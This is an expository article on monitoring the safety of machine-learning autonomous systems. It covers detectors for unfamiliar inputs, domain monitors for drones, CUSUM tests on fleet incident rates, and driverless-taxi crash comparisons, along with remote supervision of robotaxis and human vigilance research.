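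Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and unusual data, and found that excellent scores for detecting unusual images could give a false impression of safety. The scores also could not be used to identify which monitor was best at catching errors. The argument is convincing for choosing between monitors, because an unusual image does no harm if the network gets it right.

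The domain check is still necessary because the safety case contains no evidence about performance at 55 metres, so the operator could not justify relying on a correct answer there. A domain monitor is also mostly a set of simple rules about position, speed or weather, which engineers can verify much more easily than a learned detector.

The distinction also affects the remedy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, and the remedy is to keep the car in Europe. If a European sign is rare in the training images, the remedy is to add more images of it. If the network failed to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training, more images may not help, and the engineers may have to train the network differently.

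### A domain monitor over a landing pad

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes how DLR tested a monitor for a person detector meant to keep air taxis from landing on people. In the tests, held in October 2022, a six-rotor drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for people. The detector's operational design domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke at least one of these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

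The team recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that the network found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The network missed about half of the mannequins overall and 13% inside the domain. Even 13% is far too high for a landing decision based on one image. The drone could process up to 15 images per second, but misses in consecutive images are unlikely to be independent, because someone in grey clothes on grey concrete is about as hard to detect in one image as in the next. The chance of missing the same person in three consecutive images is therefore probably higher than the 0.2% expected if misses were independent.

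On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and pixel variety hardly changed. The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 in the in-domain flights without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated them perfectly. The choice of property therefore matters a great deal, since the other three would have missed the fault.

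The benefit of the domain check also depends on the test conditions. People look tiny from 80 metres, and the improvement would probably have been smaller if the comparison had included flights at 55 metres. The team calculated the results from recorded images and had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the test shows that the domain was well chosen but not that the monitor would have stopped a dangerous landing.

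### Predicting unsafe flight from hesitation

A drone's movements can also give a warning. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, studied simulated drones that flew between two box-shaped obstacles using PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. They noticed that the drones often turned back and forth before getting into trouble. Their monitor, an autoencoder, reconstructs heading commands in five-second windows. They trained it on flight far from obstacles and set it to raise an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four overlapping windows exceeded 0.3.

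Three of the researchers labelled each test flight as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain, and the majority decided. The monitor was good at detecting uncertain flights, with a precision of at least 90% and a recall of at least 84%. It was less good at predicting unsafe ones:

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights flagged | 13 (52%) | 120 (87%) |
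| Safe flights flagged | 17 | 42 |
| Precision | 43% | 74% |
| Average warning before coming within 1 metre of an obstacle | 50 seconds | 42 seconds |

The paper's summary gives the best value of each measure (74% precision, 87% recall and 50 seconds of warning), but no single test set produced all three. The 50-second warning comes from the set in which the monitor missed nearly half of the unsafe flights.

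A better autoencoder would not solve this. In 11% to 36% of the unsafe flights, the drone flew into danger without significant hesitation. In 26% to 50% of the uncertain flights, it hesitated but then found a safe way through, so even a monitor that detected hesitation perfectly would have reached only 50% precision on the first set and 74% on the second.

A 42-second warning would still be useful because it gives a remote supervisor time to look at the cameras and respond. But some warnings could have been much shorter than this average, and the simulations had no wind or moving obstacles. The method may also depend on the type of drone. The simulated drone had a single forward-facing camera and had to turn to look around, whereas a drone with cameras on every side might hesitate without turning.

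### Detectors under realistic change

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests five detectors of unfamiliar inputs on robots whose software turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Some did little better than guessing. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks from the training set and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. The detector that scored lowest on the familiar tasks scored highest of the five on the new ones, so an operator could not have chosen the best detector for new tasks from the familiar tasks alone. In tests on real robots, the Mahalanobis method scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

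High scores in other studies may simply reflect how long the runs lasted. In the robot trials in *RESCUE* (2026), all 262 failures were runs that hit the time limit, so long runs were nearly always failures. A simple monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After a correction for run length, its score fell to 0.637.

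*RESCUE* also considers whether alarms came early enough to help. Under one of the two interventions it examines, each real monitor raised its alarm too late for a rescue in more than half of the failures that allowed a comparison. The chance of rescue often ended early in these runs, so the late alarms were not entirely due to the monitors.

Many detectors reliably pick up changes but are poor at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies a general monitor to game-playing programs after changes to the game. The monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 295 cases where the program failed, but also in 73% of the 705 cases where it kept at least half of its performance. About 36% of the alarms were for actual failures, only slightly more than the 30% expected from random alarms. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*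 (2026) reports a similar result for eight prediction tasks in a COVID-19 case study. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but their readings were almost unrelated to how much the predictions worsened (a correlation of at most 0.19).

None of these studies involved drones or taxis near the public, and a detector built for one vehicle and one kind of fault can do much better, as the edge measure did with the tape. Still, the studies are a good reason to distrust a general-purpose detector until its operator has tested it on errors made by the system it will monitor.

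### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of those scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. A million scenes contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary scenes. The share of alarms that are correct is

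$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

The drone study has the same problem. A quarter of the flights in its second test set were unsafe because the researchers had designed the obstacles to cause trouble. If only 1 flight in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 74% in the study.

If a car checks one scene per second and wrongly flags 1% of them, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour. A remote supervisor of 20 such cars would receive one every five seconds on average. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists such alert overload among the ways monitors fail.

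Designers can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more unfamiliar scenes. If the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until half the alarms are correct reduces the share of unfamiliar scenes caught from 95% to about 54%. Setting this threshold by conformal calibration would require more than 18,000 ordinary scenes.

A monitoring system can wait for an alarm to persist, as Khatiri and colleagues did by averaging over four windows covering 12.5 seconds in total. A hovering drone may be able to wait that long, but a car at 25 miles per hour would travel 140 metres in that time.

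A second detector can check the first one's alarms. If it is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, it confirms 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms are correct. This arrangement requires more equipment and misses five more scenes, and it would help much less if the two detectors shared a camera.

Another option is to run the detector only where unfamiliar scenes are more likely. If 1 in 100 scenes is unfamiliar during a drone's final descent, 49% of the alarms in that phase will be correct. However, the drone then flies the rest of the route without the detector's protection.

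Designers can also match the response to how reliable the alarm is. With 105 false alarms for every correct one, a fallback is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 105 times as much harm after a correct alarm as it causes after a false one. Slowing down slightly may meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not, especially as the network would have handled many unfamiliar scenes correctly anyway.

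The least disruptive response to an alarm is to save the scene for a person to label later. An alarm that is right 0.94% of the time is useless as a reason to brake, but checking the scenes it flags is 94 times as efficient at finding unfamiliar ones as checking scenes at random. The labels also provide some of the correct answers that were missing during operation. Engineers still need to label a random sample of the scenes that raised no alarm, because those include all the unfamiliar scenes the detector missed.

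## Finding slow deterioration across a fleet

Suppose a delivery drone service has one incident per 100,000 trips, and then wear or a poor software update doubles the rate. About 99,998 of the next 100,000 trips will still end normally, and watching one of them from take-off to landing would reveal nothing about the change. A runtime monitor may not help either, because each of those trips stays within every limit. Detecting the change requires measuring the incident rate over many trips.

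Operators therefore pool records from the whole fleet. Each system logs the events that engineers chose to count, along with the place, weather and software version. The operator then divides the number of events by the exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced them, such as deliveries for a drone, miles for a taxi or cycles for a traffic signal. Without that division, an increase in activity can look like a decline in safety. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that raw counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose slightly over time, while incidents per million miles fell slightly. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the paper divided incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone.

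### Indicators and the claims they test

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires operators to use safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator consists of a metric and a threshold, and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. A claim can also fail in a way that its indicator doesn't measure.

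Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators count frequent minor events that should give an earlier warning, such as hard braking, near misses, fallback activations and requests for remote assistance. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it requires operators to record which software version produced each measurement.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works through an example of an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the main danger is that the aircraft runs off the side. One of several protections switches the network off when it performs badly. The safety case contains a claim about how reliably that protection works, and an indicator tests the claim by counting the times the protection fails to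 switch the network off.

In an example with illustrative numbers, the protection worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%), and the indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. The airport then wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so staff leave the network on longer before switching it off. The next 10 operations produce 4 failures under the original definition. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition because an operator could otherwise hide the decline by relaxing what counts as a failure.

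Combining the tests with the new operations gives 30 successes in 42 attempts, or 71%. The four failures also imply that runway markings are obscured more often than the safety case assumed. With both updates, the estimated probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. The risk is 1.49 times the approved level, although it is still classed as "low" and nobody has had an accident. When staff then relax the emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000.

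The example shows how an operator can connect a small failure to the accident it might cause, but its threshold of more than 2 failures in 10 operations would raise too many false alarms. If the protection still worked 75% of the time, as it did in testing, 47% of batches would exceed the threshold. The combined estimate is also slow to reflect change, because the 32 old tests outweigh the 10 new operations. In the new operations alone, the protection worked only 60% of the time.

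### Whether leading indicators predict injuries

The best recent evidence comes from ordinary cars. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, compared police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking by cars connected to Google's Android Auto. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjusting for road type, lanes and ramps. At one California motorway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway.

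The link between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California than in Virginia. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. The study compares places rather than time periods. It matched recent braking data to crashes from the previous ten years, so it can identify dangerous roads but can't show whether a fleet that starts braking harder will injure more people.

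*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a smaller study that compared hard braking with four and a half years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic signals. The two were strongly correlated, especially when drivers braked more than 400 feet before the stop line. The location of hard braking may therefore be as informative as its frequency.

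Some records of harsh driving are hard to interpret. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) used data from more than 700,000 vehicles but had no video to confirm what had happened. The processing removed the most violent 1% of events as possible sensor errors, and some of those may have been real collisions.

The case against leading indicators is stronger for machines than for human drivers. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for trusting near-crashes as a substitute for crashes: the two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. A software update can break either condition. If a taxi starts to brake earlier and harder for pedestrians, hard braking rises and injuries fall. The opposite happens if it stops detecting some pedestrians, and an operator that rewards its engineers for smoother rides could cause this by accident.

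Leading indicators do not always appear before danger. Some of the simulated drones that Khatiri and colleagues tested flew into danger without hesitating first. None of these studies followed a driverless fleet long enough to establish whether a rise in an indicator came before a rise in injuries. An operator should therefore treat a leading indicator as a prediction and check it against later injuries, as UL 4600 recommends. Ratiu and colleagues also suggest counting the losses that occurred without warning from a lower-level indicator. A high count means that the operator is monitoring the wrong things.

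### A running test for event counts

An operator that has chosen an event to count needs a rule for deciding when the count is too high. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard method from industrial quality control that keeps a running score, which rises with each incident and falls with each uneventful trip.

Let $r_0$ be the approved number of incidents per trip, and let $\rho$ be the increase that the operator wants to detect, so $\rho=2$ for a doubling. If incidents occur independently, the number $k$ in $n$ trips follows a Poisson distribution. The logarithm of how much more probable that number is at the worse rate than at the approved one is

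$$w = k\ln\rho - n\,r_0(\rho-1)$$

The test then has four steps:

1. Take $r_0$ from the safety case, and choose $\rho$ and an alarm threshold $h$.
2. After each batch of trips, calculate $w$.
3. Add $w$ to the score, and set the score to zero if the result is negative: $S \leftarrow \max(0,\,S+w)$.
4. Raise an alarm if $S \ge h$.

The reset in the third step prevents a good year from building up credit that would hide a later decline.

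Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, according to a company statement in the Indian business newspaper Mint. Suppose, for illustration, that the approved rate is one incident per 100,000 trips. The fleet would then have about 0.06 incidents a day, or one every 17 days. In a test designed to detect a doubling of that rate, each incident adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the score and each day subtracts 0.06, so the effect of a single incident disappears after about 12 days without another.

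A threshold of 4.6 is approximately the natural logarithm of 100, so the alarm sounds when the incidents since the score last left zero are about 100 times as probable at the doubled rate as at the approved one. Eight incidents in 15 days would trigger it, as would 20 spread evenly over 154 days.

If the rate doubles, the score rises by $0.12\times0.693-0.06\approx0.023$ a day on average. An exact calculation shows that the score takes an average of 166 days, or about five and a half months, to climb from zero to 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by the average daily rise gives 198 days, which is too long because it ignores the fact that the score can't fall below zero. In 166 days the fleet flies about a million trips and has 20 incidents instead of 10.

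| Rise the test is designed for | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2.3 | 16 months | 70 days | 7 days |
| Doubling | 4.6 | 18 years | 166 days | 14 days |
| Tenfold | 4.6 | 21 months | 105 days | 6 days |

Halving the threshold from 4.6 to 2.3 cuts the delay in detecting a doubling of risk by more than half, but makes false alarms 13 times as frequent. At a threshold of 4.6, detecting a tenfold rise in under a week requires a test designed for a rise of that size, and that test gives a false alarm every 21 months. An operator could reasonably run it alongside the test for a doubling. A small safety team can investigate one false alarm every year or two, and the alternative is to fly at twice the approved risk for months.

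The detection delay depends on the number of incidents, so monitoring a more frequent event shortens it. Suppose a leading indicator occurs once per 1,000 trips and its rate doubles when the incident rate does. At a threshold of 4.6, the test detects the doubling in about 40 hours but raises a false alarm every nine weeks. Raising the threshold to 9.2 restores the 18-year interval between false alarms and keeps the delay under four days. The shorter delay is the main reason for using leading indicators, but it depends on the unproven assumption that the two rates rise together.

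### How a pooled rate can mislead

The CUSUM calculation assumes trips are alike, but fleets rarely keep the same routes for long. Suppose a drone has 20 incidents per million trips in neighbourhoods with many trees and wires, and 5 per million in open ones. With half its trips in each, the overall rate is 12.5. Both rates then rise by half, while the service expands until only a tenth of its trips are in the difficult neighbourhoods. The overall rate falls to 9.75, even though the drone has become more dangerous in both. The operator can avoid this by giving each type of route its own approved rate and replacing $n\,r_0$ in the formula with the sum of the incidents expected on each type.

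New software causes a similar difficulty. If the operator updates its drones every six weeks, each version flies about 252,000 trips, with only two or three incidents expected at the approved rate. Ten releases that are each 7% worse than the last would almost double the risk, but if the operator restarted the score with every release and compared each version only with the one before, no single comparison would reveal the increase. The operator should therefore keep one score running across all versions, always against the approved rate, and a second for the newest version.

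Missing reports can completely hide a decline. If the incident rate doubles while staff begin to report only half of the incidents, the score does not change. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found large gaps in the descriptions that American operators attach to their mandatory crash reports. Jang used a language model to classify crashes by whether a human driver would have reported them to the police, based on the descriptions alone. Of the 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified 20 as not needing a police report because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag.

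The operators' wording also affected who seemed to be at fault. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party. When the model was given the operators' descriptions, it classified the car as the striking party in only 7 of those crashes. An analyst who relies on the descriptions would miss much of the evidence that a fleet had started to hit things more often.

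Testing the data repeatedly creates the opposite error, a false alarm. An analyst who runs a new test each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 71% chance of at least one in two years. CUSUM avoids this because its false-alarm interval is already calculated for continuous checking. However, an operator that tracks 50 indicators in ten cities has 500 scores. Even if each gives a false alarm only once in 18 years, together they would produce one about every 13 days.

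### What crash comparisons reveal about drift

The most detailed public record of a driverless fleet is Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That figure is cumulative, so it could conceal a recent decline. Subtracting the previous edition, which ended in March, gives an estimate for the latest quarter alone:

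| | Up to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Million driverless miles | 220.6 | 50.7 |
| Waymo injury crashes | 156 | 27 |
| Injury crashes expected of human drivers | 863 | 161 |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Reduction | 82% | 83% |

The crash counts are approximate because they come from published percentages, and Waymo may have revised older figures between editions. They show no sign of deterioration. The fall from 0.71 to 0.53 could be chance, since 27 crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.35 and 0.77. If Waymo's crash rate had instead doubled in that quarter, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%, which few readers would have recognized as a doubling.

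The human benchmark fell as well. Most of the drop came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the benchmark is about 4.3 injury crashes per million miles for the new miles, compared with 7.25 for the earlier ones. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive, so it probably added miles in places where human drivers crash less often, although a revision of the benchmark could have the same effect. Without the adjustment, a shift to easier streets would look like an improvement in driving. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages.

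Both editions also imply a total of three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so the latest quarter added none, although human drivers would have had about eight. This is encouraging but provisional, because Waymo confirms severity from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until the report arrives. The newest quarter is therefore the most likely to be incomplete.

The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The choice of human drivers appears to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for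 drivers of the newest cars. Waymo says that nobody publishes enough data for a similar comparison with taxi drivers or with sober, alert drivers.

Empty cars also lower injury rates, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. That part of the difference benefits the public but is not evidence of better driving.

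Jang also found that operators record the same situation differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from all other companies. Tow-aways are also an unreliable measure of severity. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because operators also tow cars that have little damage but cannot resume driving.

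The independent comparison by Teoh and colleagues shows how slowly such evidence accumulates. It is based on 64 Waymo crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag. The worrying result for Austin, where Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, came from only 555,000 miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that human drivers averaged 4.06 crashes per million miles across the four cities. At that rate, they would have had about two crashes over the Austin distance, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the conclusion.

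David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale. But CBT News' *Waymos safer than humans* quotes him as saying that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". This criticism matters more for monitoring than any dispute over the exact percentage. The data ended in 2024 and the results appeared in 2026, so the results could not have shown a decline that began in 2025.

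When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown and now covers 100 million miles in about six months. That shortens the wait, but the total mileage still combines many software versions.

### Two cable strikes a year apart

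In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 hit an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a delivery. A year later, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. According to Mint, the customer's husband told a local television station that he had seen the drone under the wire and realised it would hit the wire as it rose. The drone lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary report, the drone also became entangled in power lines.

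A count alone cannot establish that these two events are a pattern. Amazon said it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. If its drones flew 500,000 trips between the two strikes, and the safety case allowed one cable strike per million trips, there would be a 39% chance of at least one more strike in that time, and the CUSUM score would reach only 0.9. If the safety case allowed one per ten million, the chance would be about 5%. Amazon has not published the rate it considers acceptable.

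The answer also depends on which events count as similar. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that another MK30 hit a building in Richardson, Texas, after the Waco strike. If every collision with a fixed object counts, there are five: that crash, the two crane strikes at Tolleson and the two cable strikes. Anyone who chooses the category after seeing the crashes can make almost any group of them look like a pattern. An operator should therefore define its categories in advance and compare the number of events in each with the rate expected for that category.

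In both cable strikes, the drone had completed a delivery and hit a thin cable while climbing. The safety case may assume that a drone can safely climb through the air it has just descended through. If so, that assumption would fail if a gust of wind pushed the drone into a wire a few feet to one side. Investigators have not established that this happened, but an operator could test whether it could in an afternoon with a cable and a drone.

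A single incident can be enough to reveal a fault. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars on millions of miles of data and not on an isolated incident, but that standard suits the question of whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, not the search for faults. If a drone's safety case includes the claim that the drone will not climb into a cable it could have detected, one strike disproves the claim, however many deliveries succeed. The Waco strike was sufficient reason to look for the cause, and the second strike is reason to ask whether Amazon's response to the first was adequate.

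### Releasing changes in stages

An operator can choose when to update software and which vehicles receive the update. In a staged rollout, a small part of the fleet gets the new version first, and the rest follows if the results are acceptable. While both versions are running, the operator can compare them in the same week and weather, without having to work out whether a storm or a new route explains a difference.

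Suppose the two versions fly equal numbers of trips on similar routes and have 12 incidents between them. If they are equally safe, each incident is as likely to involve one as the other. The chance that 10 or more of the 12 involve the new version is then 1.9%, so that result would be good evidence that the update is worse. The operator doesn't need to know the normal incident rate for that week to make this comparison.

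Staging does not speed up the detection of rare incidents, however, because fewer drones produce fewer of them. If an update makes incidents ten times as frequent, the test designed for a tenfold rise takes about 56 days to raise an alarm when a tenth of the fleet receives the update, compared with 6 days when the whole fleet does. In either case, between three and four incidents occur on average before the alarm. Staging does reduce the number of incidents after the alarm. If engineers need three days to diagnose the fault and withdraw the update, they can expect 1.8 further incidents with the whole fleet exposed and 0.18 with a tenth of it.

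Small stages are much more informative when the monitored events are frequent. If drones normally abort one delivery in fifty, monitoring a group that flies 600 trips a day would detect a doubling of that rate in about two days, even at a threshold of 9.2. An operator should therefore expand a release after a set number of trips rather than days, and base that number on the smallest decline it wants to detect.

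Waymo also opens its service in new cities in stages. Its cars first drive with a specialist on board, then without one but carrying only employees, and later with members of the public. In Houston and Dallas, it admitted people from an interest list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August, after serving more than 100,000 riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. These stages limit how many people are exposed to a fault specific to one city, but not how many are exposed to a fault in software that every city receives at once.

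A rollback returns vehicles to the previous software version. It shortens the response because engineers can withdraw an update before they understand what is wrong with it. If the incident rate then falls, the update was probably responsible, and if it stays high, the cause may be in the surroundings or the hardware. To make rollbacks possible, the operator has to keep the old version compatible with current maps and sensors. It must also weigh the return of the faults that the update corrected.

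## People supervising from a distance

Most driverless taxi operators employ remote supervisors to help when a car stops at a junction because its software cannot tell whether to go. The car needs an answer within seconds or minutes, whereas rolling back a bad update can take days. Services differ in what they allow supervisors to do.

### Four roles at the console

A person at a console can watch, answer, drive or order a stop.

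Watching means following one or more vehicles continuously and noticing problems without being prompted. Amazon's remote pilots do this for its delivery drones. Answering means waiting for a vehicle to send a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and replying with information or a suggested path. Driving means controlling the steering and speed over a radio link. Ordering a stop means telling one vehicle or a fleet to pull over, land or stay put. Stopping a vehicle requires a less detailed view of the scene than driving it, but the vehicle still needs somewhere safe to stop.

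In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven use people to answer questions from their vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's staff can only give its driverless trucks information or advice, and that a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' replies with figures they later gave for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Markey's office published on 31 March.

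| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way link delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
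| Waymo | Advise, and in rare cases move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that says its staff can drive its cars remotely. They may take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and only after every other option has failed. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew.

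Waymo says that its staff only advise and that it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles. That comes close to driving, although Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. In China, Baidu has advertised a remote driving service since 2020.

Link delay matters most for driving. A car at 10 miles per hour covers 4.5 metres per second, so if the picture takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, the remote driver sees the car 1.3 metres behind its true position. At 2 miles per hour, the error is 27 centimetres. A command to brake then takes further time to reach the car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's speed limit is therefore sensible, but the public needs to know Tesla's delay more than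 any other company's.

Advice is less sensitive to delay. According to Waymo's reply, a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Most of that is presumably the agent's thinking time, so the extra tenth of a second for agents in the Philippines makes little difference. The scene can change far more while the agent decides, so Markey's office seems to overstate the risk when it treats that tenth as serious for a car that has stopped to ask a question. All seven companies say their software rejects unsafe advice, but this protection can fail, as it did when a Waymo car in Austin followed an agent's wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus.

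### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven would say how often its vehicles need help. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan.

Tesla and Waymo said that how often their cars ask for remote help is a trade secret. Waymo said that competitors could use the figure to judge its engineering progress, and that the raw number is not "material" because its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. May Mobility argued that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy. Motional gave a breakdown without a total. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show how often they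 ask for help overall.

Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes a blunter explanation from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who said companies keep quiet "because then it would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are".

May Mobility's objection is fair, but a common definition would resolve it. Companies could report, for instance, each time a vehicle waited in traffic for more than 30 seconds for a reply. A high rate would not prove that a car was unsafe, since a car programmed to be cautious sends more requests. The rate matters mainly because it determines how many people a service needs when many cars send requests at once.

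Waymo also considers its ratio of agents to vehicles confidential, although the same letter states that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The fleet had grown by November 2026. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports a recall of about 4,500 cars, which would mean about 64 per agent if there were still 70 agents on duty.

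These figures limit the request rate only loosely. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, and the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, which leaves 10.6 seconds of attention per mile. If an answer takes ten seconds, the cars could be requesting help anywhere from once a mile to once every thousand miles.

### Why people miss what they are watching for

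During the Second World War, British radar operators on long anti-submarine patrols missed signals they should have seen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He asked people to watch a pointer that stepped around a blank dial once a second, and press a key whenever it made a double step. That happened only 12 times in each half-hour. People missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline in this way.

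Reliable automation causes a different problem, which researchers call complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

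The difference disappeared when the gauges were the only task. Complacency therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention, and a remote supervisor with twenty drones must divide it many ways. Faults were also far more frequent in the experiment than in real use, so people who wait months for a failure may do worse than the participants did.

False alarms make supervisors less attentive. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. If 1% of the alarms from a detector of unfamiliar scenes were correct, a supervisor who responded this way would ignore nearly all of them, including nearly all the correct ones.

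In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the parts they could not automate. The operator gets little practice, but has to take over just when something unusual has happened and the work requires more skill than normal. Careful attention cannot solve this problem. Waymo's tool for moving a car off a fast road is an example, because the first agent to use it outside training will do so beside fast traffic.

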